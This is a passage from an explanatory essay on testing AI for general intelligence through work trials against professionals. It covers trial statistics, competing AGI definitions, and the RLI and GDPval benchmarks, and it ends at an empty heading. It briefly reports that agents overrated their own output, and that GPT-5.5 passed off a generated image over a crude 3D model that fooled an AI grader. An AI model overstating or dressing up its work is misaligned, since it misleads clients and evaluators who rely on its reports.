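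The organizers also have to define "resolved." The financial firm's database had six codes for the outcome of a call, and Mehrotra and colleagues counted four as successes, including the final call in a series about the same problem and a catchall category for odd calls. A stricter count would have produced a lower resolution rate from the same conversations. The organizers must also assign calls to the two sides at random. In the simulations, changing only which operators received which calls raised the resolution rate from 85.3% to 90.6%, a difference slightly larger than the 5-point margin.

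### Why one operator is not enough

The formula assumes that calls are independent, but calls handled by the same person are not, because a good operator is more likely to resolve each one. If one unusually good operator takes all 630 calls, the organizers learn very little about operators in general.

Surgeons pose the same problem in medical trials. Cook, Bruckner and colleagues (2012), in *Clustering in surgical trials*, measured it with the intracluster correlation, ρ, which is the share of all the variation in an outcome that comes from differences between surgeons. Across ten surgical trials, ρ was close to zero for how healthy patients felt a year later, but its median was 0.39 for the length of the operation. When each surgeon performs only one of the treatments, as each operator here works only for the human side, researchers have to multiply the sample size by

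1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of cases per surgeon.

A ρ of 0.05 is plausible for this hypothetical call center, though no published figure exists. At that value, operators' true resolution rates would typically differ from the 85% average by about 8 points. If ten operators took 63 calls each, the multiplier would be 1 + 62 × 0.05 = 4.1, and their 630 calls would count as only about 154 independent ones. However many calls those ten operators took, the total would never count as more than 10/0.05 = 200. Adding operators would solve the problem, and 62 of them taking 20 calls each would be enough.

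That arrangement is also more practical. Chats at the software company lasted 40 minutes on average, so one person would need more than ten working weeks to take 630 of them in turn, but less than two days to take twenty. The organizers could cut the number of operators by up to half by having the AI take several thousand calls, which would remove nearly all the uncertainty on the AI's side of the comparison.

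The AI's calls don't need the same multiplier, because the organizers are testing one particular AI rather than a sample from a population of AIs. But the organizers do need to repeat the trial. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, notes that one model's results can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. An AI with a memory might also draw the wrong lesson from an early call and apply it to hundreds of later ones. Running the trial several times from a fresh start would show how often that happens.

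AI testers regularly make this mistake. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, reanalyzed a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The standard error, the usual measure of a score's uncertainty, tripled once he accounted for the similarity between questions on the same passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A company that made the same mistake with a work trial could announce AGI because of random variation in the scores.

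### From one job to most jobs

To learn whether an AI can do jobs in general, the organizers need to test it on several, drawn at random from a list.

Suppose the AI would fail at a share q of the jobs on the list. The chance that it passes one randomly drawn job is 1 − q, and the chance that it passes n in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. If it does pass all n, the organizers can rule out any value of q that would have made such a streak less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

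(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten jobs, q = 1 − 0.741, or about 26%. Getting q below 5% takes more than log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4 jobs, so at least 59.

| Jobs passed without a failure | Share of jobs that could still defeat the AI (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a particular side effect, and warn against concluding that the drug is harmless. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains a shortcut that drug safety specialists use, called the rule of three. If none of n patients has the side effect, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. For ten jobs that gives 30%, close to the exact figure.

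The 26% is an upper limit, and the AI might be able to do every job on the list. The calculation also applies only to that list, so if it contains only jobs that people can do remotely, 59 passes don't show whether the AI could do nursing. The result also depends on whether the organizers draw job titles or workers, because drawing workers would select common jobs such as customer support much more often than rare ones.

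A good AI system would also be likely to fail at least one trial in a long series. With the sample sizes above, an AI that is exactly as good as people has an 80% chance of passing each trial. Its chance of passing ten in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and of passing 59 in a row about two in a million. To give it an 80% chance of passing all 59, the organizers would need to raise its chance of passing each trial to 99.6%, which takes about 1,900 calls a side rather than 630. Alternatively, they could allow one failure. An AI that passed 92 of 93 randomly drawn jobs would also have shown, with 95% confidence, that it would fail at fewer than 5% of jobs.

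Repeated attempts could let an inadequate AI pass by luck. An AI that falls short by exactly the allowed margin has a 5% chance of passing any one trial. If its developer can enter 14 slightly different versions and announce only the best result, the chance that at least one passes is about even. Developers would therefore have to register every attempt in advance and publish the failures.

Many jobs don't divide into hundreds of short tasks. An accountant might complete one substantial piece of work a day, or five in a week's trial. At that rate, 630 pieces would take 126 accountants. Detailed scores give more information than a pass or fail, so fewer pieces would be needed, but 59 trials of this kind would still be a very large project. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh as saying that the "G" in AGI probably means "there will never be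 a single test." A Turing-AGI Test that supported a claim of generality would consist of dozens of tests.

Refuting a premature claim of AGI would take much less work than confirming a genuine one. Under Ng's definition, one clear failure is enough to refute a claim, and the judge can look for it wherever the AI seems weakest.

### Freedom against comparability

The table above assumes that jobs are drawn at random, so it doesn't apply if the judge picks jobs to expose the AI's weaknesses. The two methods can be combined by drawing the job at random and letting the judge design the trial. If the draw produced insurance claims handler, for instance, the judge would invent the insurer, its policies and a suspicious claim for the third day. This keeps the work secret and the sample random, and the judge gives up only the choice of occupation, which is the choice most open to favoritism.

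Letting judges invent the job also makes it harder to compare AI systems. Miller shows why testers should give two systems the same questions. When both systems tend to do badly on the same questions, comparing their scores question by question removes much of the variation that comes from which questions were chosen. In his example, where the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a third. If a judge invents a new job for each system, the organizers lose this advantage. They also can't tell whether one system did better because it was more capable or because its job was easier.

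They could avoid this by testing in rounds. The judge would invent a trial and keep it secret until every AI and every professional in that round had started it. The organizers would then publish the trial and never use it again. In a call center trial, actors could play the same customers for everyone. Readers could compare systems from different rounds by how far each scored above or below the professionals in its own round. The comparison would be rough, since one round's professionals might be better than another's, but it would be much fairer than comparing raw scores.

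Every round of the Turing-AGI Test needs new work and new professionals, so it would cost far more than rerunning a fixed test set. *More than Marketing?* (2024) interviewed people who use AI benchmarks in their work. They valued free-form evaluation by people partly because it stays useful after AI systems have mastered the benchmarks, but many said the expense put them off doing it thoroughly. Work trials would also stay useful, but they would cost much more than free-form evaluation.

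### Can any job be new to the AI?

Keeping the task secret does little good if the AI's training has, in effect, already covered the job. A contributor to DeepLearning.AI's forum raised this objection in *The Batch*, arguing roughly that a judge can grade a task only if it has some structure, and that this structure has to come from known fields, tools and kinds of logic. Language models have been trained on all of these. In this view, even a newly built call center simulation will have familiar screens, instructions and procedures, so an AI might pass by recombining patterns from its training without learning anything during the trial.

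The contributor accepted that an AI that did this as well as a person would be "profoundly valuable," but suggested that the test measures "integration fluency," the ability to combine known ideas in new settings under time pressure and with feedback. On this view, passing the test wouldn't prove that the AI learns or reasons as people do.

The premise is mostly right, but it is also true of people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe support conversations as a series of pattern-matching problems. When a customer can't log in, the operator thinks of the usual causes and asks whether caps lock is on. A new hire who has used computers for twenty years recognizes most of these problems on the first morning, and nobody concludes that they can't learn. If using familiar parts rules out real learning, no gradable test could detect it in a machine or a person.

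Some direct evidence also shows that AI can learn unfamiliar rules during a test. Players of the puzzle games in ARC Prize's benchmark start without knowing the rules or even the goal. GPT-6 Astra worked out how the games behaved, invented a shorthand to keep track of them and, in its better harness, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The people were members of the public whom ARC Prize hadn't selected for skill, and the median counted only those who finished the level. ARC Prize cautions that the games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work. A determined skeptic could add that the games, too, are made of familiar parts, but could then no longer use the objection to predict anything that an AI will fail to do.

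A narrower version of it is more convincing. Companies store enormous numbers of customer service conversations that AI developers can train on, while other jobs leave much less of a written record. An AI that passes the test in a call center may therefore have been unusually well prepared, and its result may not predict how well it would do jobs it had less preparation for. Choosing jobs at random partly solves this, since some of them will be poorly documented.

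The judge can further reduce the advantage of prior training by inventing rules that contradict normal practice and that the AI could not have seen before, such as a company giving refunds only to customers who complain by post. The organizers could then test each subject before and after the training period. An AI that resolves 84% of calls before training and 85% afterwards already had the skill. One that goes from 40% to 85% learned most of it on the job, and comparing its improvement with the professionals' would show whether it learned as quickly as they did. Ng's pass condition does not distinguish between these two systems, even though his older definition of AGI depended on the ability to learn.

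## Whether doing a job is the right measure of general intelligence

Even a perfectly run work trial would show only that an AI can do a job, and researchers disagree about whether that amounts to general intelligence. Nils Nilsson and Mustafa Suleyman wanted to judge AI by its work years before Ng did. Others would measure how efficiently an AI learns, how it scores on a range of mental abilities, or how hard it is to find a task the AI can't do. A group writing in *Science* in August 2026 objects to using people as the standard at all.

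### Work tests before Ng's

Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed an "employment test" in 2005 to replace the Turing test. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his rule, which scores AI by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, took his examples from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 jobs. If machines could do 300 of 1,500 jobs, AI would score 20%.

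Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that his employment test was far too hard. People already do all the jobs in it, so his reply was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" This is still the best argument for testing AI on work. Jobs are a large, ready-made sample of what people can do, and because nobody chose them with AI in mind, they include many tasks that AI researchers would never think to test.

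Nilsson's score also gives partial credit, which Ng's pass-or-fail test does not. But one versatile system and a thousand specialized programs could earn the same score, and "acceptably" is probably a lower standard than Ng's "as well as a skilled human."

Suleyman (2023), a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a single, much harder job in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*. An AI would get $100,000 and have a few months to turn it into $1 million on a retail website. It would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns. People would still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the documents. Suleyman thought something like this could be as little as two years away.

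This test hardly needs a judge, because the bank balance decides the result. But profit depends heavily on luck. If a thousand AIs tried and one made a million dollars because it happened to pick a fashionable product, that would be weak evidence that it could do so again. The test also has no human comparison, and most people would surely fail it. Suleyman wanted to detect what he calls artificial capable intelligence, a stage he expected long before AGI, when AI can achieve complicated goals with little oversight. He doesn't claim to be testing intelligence "as such."

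Ng's main addition is a procedure for finding out whether a machine can do a job, which Nilsson's rule leaves open. Ng would have a judge train the AI and a professional for the same unannounced job, then compare their work. The training and the secrecy make it harder for a specialized program to pass, because a developer can't build one for a job they don't know about. Unlike Nilsson's rule, Ng's test gives no partial score and leaves out jobs that require physical work.

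### Learning efficiency and ARC-AGI-3

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks, has since 2019 defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He thinks a list of accomplishments is the wrong kind of evidence for it, because enough data and engineering can make a system skilled at a particular task without making it any better at learning the next one. His foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can." On this view, AI could automate a great deal of work without getting closer to AGI.

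The games in ARC-AGI-3 take place on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The player has a few keys and must discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge of the world would be little help. They also kept 110 of the 135 games private and designed them to differ from the public ones.

The score for each level depends on how many actions the AI takes (a) compared with a human baseline (h):

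level score = (h / a)²

An AI scores 25% if it takes twice as many actions as the baseline, and 1% if it takes ten times as many. Later levels count for more, and a cap prevents one lucky shortcut from inflating the average.

To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who finished it. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. So the paper's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people can solve each game, though a typical person might fail many of them.

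In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5%. The testers stopped an AI after five times the human median number of actions, so even one that finished every level just within that limit would have scored about 4%. The models must therefore have left most levels unfinished.

By November, several models had scored above 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's perfect score required a provider adapter, a harness built around the developer's own memory features. Zvi Mowshowitz gives lower scores with the standard harness in two November newsletters, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

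| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | – | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The March test used a bare prompt and carried the model's replies forward, which is close to today's standard harness. So even without the adapters, the best score rose from 0.5% to 79% in eight months.

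People disagree about how much the adapter contributed to the result. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than it scored at maximum reasoning in the standard harness. But ARC Prize describes only memory features in the adapter and no game strategies, so the model still has to work out the rules. Researchers at Duke University had built a more specialized harness, which raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% covers a whole set of private games, so its improvement is much more general.

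Near-perfect scores don't settle whether these models are AGI, even by Chollet's definition. AGI Society reports that ARC Prize warns against treating them as proof. One reason is that the score counts moves and ignores the thinking between them. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than people, but its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if the set still contained 55 games. ARC Prize paid people about $13 to $21 an attempt, including bonuses.

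The other reason is that a narrow system can do well. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline, and a good score in a competition devoted to these games is little evidence that a system could learn bookkeeping. Developers of general models can also prepare for the benchmark by training on many similar games. Chollet's team suspects that this happened with the earlier versions, intentionally or not. When it tested Gemini 3 on one of them, the model's reasoning used ARC's number codes for colors, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. Ng's complaint about fixed test sets therefore partly applies even to a benchmark that keeps most of its tasks private.

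### Profiles of mental abilities

Two other groups start from psychology and divide intelligence into ten parts. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses an established model of human abilities and sets the standard at the level of a well-educated adult. Kahn reports that the best system they tested, GPT-5, scored 57%.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, attention and social cognition. It proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education, and suggests that AGI must reach the human median in all ten faculties. As Kahn explains, current models have "jagged" profiles: they beat most people at mathematics or factual recall but fall far behind at learning from experience or understanding social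 situations. DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for better tests of the five faculties that existing benchmarks measure worst.

The DeepMind rule is stricter than it sounds. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (½¹⁰) would reach the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, only about one person in 11 would pass, so most competent employees would fail. The rule is useful for finding serious gaps in a machine's abilities, but it doesn't describe a typical human.

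A profile can explain a failure better than a work trial can. If an AI does badly in a call center, the judge may not know whether it forgot the refund policy or misunderstood the customer, and separate tests of memory and social cognition could help find out. It's less clear that good scores predict good work. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that AI needs tests of its own. Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI.

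Ng's test has this problem too. An employer who watches an applicant handle three difficult customers can reasonably guess how the applicant will handle a fourth, partly because the employer knows how human abilities fit together. A judge has less basis for that guess with an AI. The work trial measures job performance directly, so the judge doesn't have to infer it from a memory test, but the judge still has to infer how the AI would do in other jobs.

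The two approaches also treat memory differently. Hendrycks and colleagues turned off external tools when they tested long-term memory, because they think such workarounds hide a weakness. The AI in Ng's test has a computer and could keep a file of everything the supervisor said. An employer has no reason to care that the AI's unaided memory is poor if it reliably consults that file on the third day. If it doesn't, the work will suffer and the judge can see that.

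### Months of looking for failures

Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, would test for AGI in two stages, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. The AI would first have to pass a suite of cognitive tasks that people typically do. Teams of people would then spend months looking for weak points, with access to every detail of the system. If they found none, Legg would call the system "minimal AGI." He reserves "full AGI" for a system capable of the entire range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies.

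The search can find rare failures that random sampling misses. An AI that fails at 1% of jobs has a 55% chance of passing 59 randomly drawn ones (0.99⁵⁹), even if the judge makes no mistakes. A good team that could study how the system works might find one of the jobs it fails at in a week. But there is no formula for how much confidence to have after months of finding nothing, because that depends on the searchers' skill and effort.

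The searchers would also have to agree on what counts as a weak point. People fall for optical illusions and make mistakes in long division, so a failure should count only if typical people would succeed at the same task. Ng's side-by-side comparison would be a good way to check this. When the searchers suspect a weakness, a judge could build a work trial around it for the AI and several professionals.

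### The objection to using people as the standard

José Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins and colleagues reject the comparison that all these tests share. Their *Science* article, "The next Turing tests," argues that Turing's focus on human-like intelligence still distorts discussion of AGI, even though researchers largely abandoned his test as a benchmark years ago. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from a Cambridge research center, sets out the three standpoints they recommend in place of asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a person:

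- **Diversity:** whether the system's particular strengths and weaknesses suit a role, with no single ladder leading up to human level.
- **Partnership:** whether people who work with it become more capable over time, or come to rely on it too much and lose skills.
- **Systemicity:** whether using it benefits society as a whole, beyond its immediate user.

In a call center, evaluators might turn AI off after a year and see whether the operators could still solve problems. They might also check whether customers with unusual problems could still reach someone able to help. Ng's trial would measure neither, and several days would be too short to do so.

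One argument for this change is that benchmarks influence what developers build. *ai evaluation with humans* argues that testing AI mainly on doing tasks in place of people steers research toward replacing them, which can lower wages and increase inequality. Ng can't easily dismiss this, because he himself complains that developers tune their models to benchmarks. If passing the Turing-AGI Test became the industry's most prestigious achievement, companies would presumably tune their models to do whole jobs without people.

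Hernández-Orallo argued in an earlier OECD chapter that people have kept working in fields where AI has had a large impact, but at different tasks, such as setting goals and monitoring the systems. A trial in which the AI and a professional separately do the old version of a job would miss that change.

None of this shows that Ng's test would give a wrong answer about AGI. An AI could make every operator better at the job without being close to AGI, and one that matched people at everything could still be bad for society. The *Science* group thinks those effects matter more than whether an AI is AGI. Ng needs to ask the AGI question because companies keep making claims about AGI, and measuring how well an AI works with people couldn't refute them.

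### Jobs without general intelligence, and the reverse

A machine can certainly do one job without general intelligence. Automatic telephone exchanges took over from switchboard operators with no intelligence at all.

Success at many jobs is better evidence, but the ARC-AGI-3 paper suggests how a system might achieve it without being intelligent in Chollet's sense. It argues that current models can automate a field if their training covers enough of the relevant knowledge and there is an exact way to check their answers. A company could pay to meet those conditions for each of the 1,500 occupations on Nilsson's list. Its system would then score 100% on the employment test but might still be unable to do a job that wasn't on the list. Keeping the choice of job secret wouldn't expose this, because the company would have prepared the system for every listed job. The judge would have to invent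 work that the preparation didn't cover.

It is uncertain how well this describes the best models now. According to the March paper, AI's reasoning was tied to its knowledge of a field, whereas human reasoning wasn't. GPT-6 Astra's September results on games designed to require almost no knowledge are evidence against that. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the results impressive but expected plenty of problems with open-ended, real-world tasks. A work trial could test that prediction.

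Konigsberg (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Beyond Behavior*, arguing that Turing's decision to count only behavior as evidence of intelligence has constrained AI research for seven decades. *From Imitation to Insight*, by Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl, reports similar interest in the processes behind behavior at a Cambridge conference on what should follow Turing's test. Two systems could produce identical work, one by reasoning and the other by recalling similar cases. If the second would fail when the job changed, evidence about its inner workings would be a valuable warning, though a longer trial or one with more unusual tasks might reveal the same weakness. If the two would behave alike in every possible job, refusing to call the second one intelligent is a choice about how to define "intelligent".

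Cases of general intelligence without success at a job are easier to find, because people provide them. After three days' training as a financial examiner, a good paralegal would probably do worse than an experienced examiner, but nobody would conclude that the paralegal lacked general intelligence. If every trial used experienced professionals as the comparison, no human could pass a long series of trials. A system could therefore be as versatile as an ordinary person and still fail Ng's test repeatedly. Those failures would refute a claim of AGI under Ng's definition, which covers every intellectual task that some human can do, but not under Legg's minimal version. To test for minimal AGI, an organizer could compare the system with beginners.

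A model can also be good at learning but less good at using a computer. GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly on the ARC games with its adapter, but AGI Society lists its score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, as 72.6%. The two scores aren't on the same scale, and people might not do better than 72.6%. But the model still failed many ordinary computer tasks of the kind a remote worker has to be able to do.

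### What a computer leaves out

Nilsson's slides give 22 examples of jobs. Eight are manual, including dishwasher, roofer's helper and small engine repairer, and several more, such as security guard and tour guide, must be done in person. An AI that could do every computer-based job perfectly would score about half on this sample. Ng also rules out a webcam, so the marriage counselor on Nilsson's list would have to work by voice or text.

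Leaving out manual work is reasonable up to a point, since a person who can't move their hands is no less intelligent. But manual jobs also involve thinking. A home health aide has to notice that a client has stopped eating, and a cleaner has to find everything in a stranger's house. The Foresight Institute's article mentions the Wozniak test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a randomly chosen home, and treats it as one small part of a housekeeper's job. Most of the difficulty is in understanding an unfamiliar kitchen, and a test limited to office software leaves that out along with the lifting and pouring.

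A judge could restore some of this within Ng's rules by having the AI and the professional control the same robot over the internet. The robot's clumsiness would then handicap both, and the comparison would depend mostly on how well each understood the room. This setup would be expensive, and a person used to working with their own hands would need time to adjust.

### Disagreements about facts and about the word

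Experiments could settle some of these disputes. Researchers could put a dozen AI systems through the ARC games, a set of faculty tests and the same work trials, and see whether the games or the faculty tests better predicted performance in the trials. They could also check whether an AI that passed trials in fifty occupations did equally well in a newly invented one. If it did, Chollet's worry that training can produce skill without general intelligence would matter much less in practice. It would be harder to test whether benchmarks based on replacing people really lead developers to build replacements.

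Experiments can't settle other disputes, such as whether AGI should mean matching a typical adult, a well-educated one or the best professional in each field, or whether it should include dishwashing. Johnson reports that four academics at UC San Diego argued in *Nature* that AGI has already arrived, while Ng thinks it is many decades away. They may disagree somewhat about what current systems can do, but a gap of decades is much easier to explain if they mean different things by AGI.

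Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023) avoids some of these problems by rating performance, generality and autonomy separately. A company could then say that its system matched skilled professionals in 40% of computer-based jobs with a person checking its work once a day. Readers could judge that claim without first agreeing on a definition of AGI, and a series of work trials could test it.

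Surveys could at least test Ng's claim about what the public means by AGI. If he is right, a work test is the appropriate way to check what companies tell the public, even if Chollet has the better theory of intelligence.

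## Benchmarks that compare AI with professionals on set tasks

Nobody has run a series of Ng's work trials, but several groups have given AI systems real assignments and compared the results with professionals' work. The scores vary widely, for reasons that matter to anyone designing a Turing-AGI Test. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, matched or beat professionals on about 71% of tasks in one benchmark, GDPval, but on 2.5% of projects in another, the Remote Labor Index.

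### Freelance projects with a finished answer

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, recruited 358 freelancers from the website Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They threw out more than half of the samples, added some work from elsewhere and were left with 240 projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis.

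Each project consists of a client's brief, the files needed to do the work and the freelancer's finished version. In one, a tree-care company wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a voiceover it has already recorded. In another, the client wants a 3D model and realistic images of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. The freelancers reported spending a median of 11.5 hours on a project. The average was 28.9 hours, because some projects took more than 100. The median price was $200, and the projects cost about $144,000 in total.

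Three reviewers compare the AI's files with the brief and with the freelancer's version. Each judges whether the AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The team first tried detailed checklists, but an AI's design could meet every item on the list and still fall short of professional standards.

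Reviewers agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because they rejected almost everything in the first tests. Two reviewers who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Reviewers spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each project. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced reviewers and giving them more time.

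RLI includes only one professional's work per project, and that work passes by definition. A second freelancer's attempt at the same brief would surely fail some of the time, though nobody knows how often. If reviewers never called a tie, an AI as good as the freelancers would pass on about half the projects. The freelancers may also have sold the researchers their better work, or work they had revised after hearing from the client, while the AI gets only the brief. An automation rate of 100% is therefore a much higher standard than Ng's "as well as a skilled human."

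### From 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year

In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. These were mostly cheap projects, worth a total of $1,720, or 1.2% of the value of all projects. Across all the agents, reviewers found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. Some videos lasted only seconds when the client had asked for minutes. The agents did best at audio editing, logos, reports and interactive charts.

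Scores have since risen quickly. The July figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November figures appear in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

| Model | Published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
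| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

Better models are part of the reason, but the testers also improved the harness before the July round. They put each model in its developer's own coding agent, on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and gave it up to 24 hours per project. The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent as a critic, because the first agent, the worker, tended to overrate its own output. When the worker finished, the critic opened the files, took screenshots and checked them against the brief as a demanding client would. The worker then revised its work until the critic approved it or the money ran out.

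The spending cap also rose. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a limit of $30 per project for the original setup. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. Half the freelancers' projects cost $200 or less, so on the cheapest ones, running Fable 5 could have cost more than the client paid the freelancer.

Before July, the record was 4.2%, set by Claude Opus 4.6. No model has a published score in both the old and new harnesses, so it's impossible to tell how much of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% came from the critic, the software or the extra money. The July models are easier to compare with one another because they all had a critic and similar tools.

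Fable 5's initial score of 16.1% came from a test that stopped partway through. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that on 12 June the US government barred non-citizens from using the model over its cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, Fable 5 had completed 218 of the 240 projects and would have scored 14.6% if it had failed the other 22. The later figure of 15.8% corresponds to 38 passes out of 240, so Fable 5 seems to have attempted the remaining projects and passed three of them.

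Scale Labs doesn't publish a margin of error, but it is easy to estimate one. Fable 5.2's 41.3% corresponds to 99 projects out of 240, which gives a standard error of

√(0.4125 × 0.5875 / 240) ≈ 0.032

and a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 47%. The interval for Fable 5 is about 11% to 20%, so luck can't explain the improvement between them. The difference between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on the other hand, is a single project.

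The best automation rate has doubled about every three months since October 2025. Hinchcliffe, an industry analyst, warns against extending this trend because a percentage can't keep doubling. One more doubling would take the rate to 83%, and a second would take it past 100%. Even so, a year of such progress makes Ng's forecast of "many decades" harder to defend, at least for freelance work.

The automation rate counts only projects that AI completes in full, so the latest score isn't directly comparable to Ng's estimate at Davos that AI can handle 30 to 40% of most jobs, though the figures sound close. An AI that could do only 40% of the work in every project would have an automation rate of zero.

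### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

OpenAI's GDPval tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished version of each. Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's version with the professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie. When OpenAI introduced the benchmark in autumn 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of the comparisons. In December, GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71%.

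The difference from RLI most likely comes from the kind of work each benchmark covers. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering activities that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administrative work. These are among the tasks language models do best. RLI has much more design, video and 3D modeling, where an agent must operate specialized software and look carefully at the result. The few projects that agents passed in October 2025 fit this explanation, since they included reports and charts that required only code.

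The size of the assignment probably matters less. An RLI project is a whole commission, while a GDPval task may be one piece of a larger job. But longer RLI projects are no harder for AI than shorter ones, so length alone is unlikely to explain the gap of nearly 70 points.

The judging also differs. In GDPval, the AI gets credit if an expert prefers its version or likes both equally. In RLI, a reviewer must also decide that a client would accept the AI's version. RLI reviewers know which version is the AI's, which could make them harsher, or at least more inclined to look for typical AI mistakes. Having the same experts grade both sets of work, once blind and once not, could test this.

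Nobody has published such an experiment, so the two benchmarks can't show exactly how far AI is from professional standards. But they show how much the result of Ng's test would depend on the judge's choice of tasks. In the same month, GPT-5.2 could have passed with a judge who set memos and spreadsheets and failed badly with one who set animations.

### AI graders are fooled by better work

Reviewing 240 projects by hand is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. Its AI judge opened both versions in the appropriate software, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers tuned the judge's threshold on four older models until its overall pass rate matched the human reviewers' 3.3%, then tried the judge on two newer models.

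| Model | Human reviewers | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. It could help a developer check whether a new version is better than the last, but it would be dangerous to use in a Turing-AGI Test, which measures the AI against a fixed standard.

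One of the architecture projects shows how such a judge can go wrong. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic images of it. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking image, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. Catching this requires opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry. The Center for AI Safety thinks AI judges miss such problems because they are bad at using professional software, a weakness that also limits the AI workers.

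OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with GDPval, perhaps because office documents are easier to inspect than 3D models. Its automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another, and OpenAI doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for them.

A better AI judge may be possible, but the RLI result shows that comparing its judgments with people's on last year's models isn't enough. The organizers of a work trial would have to check it on the system they were testing, which means hiring human assessors anyway. Those assessors could be fooled too, especially if they had only 11 minutes. As AI's mistakes become less obvious, assessors may need to spend longer on each project to stay as accurate.

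### Task length and difficulty

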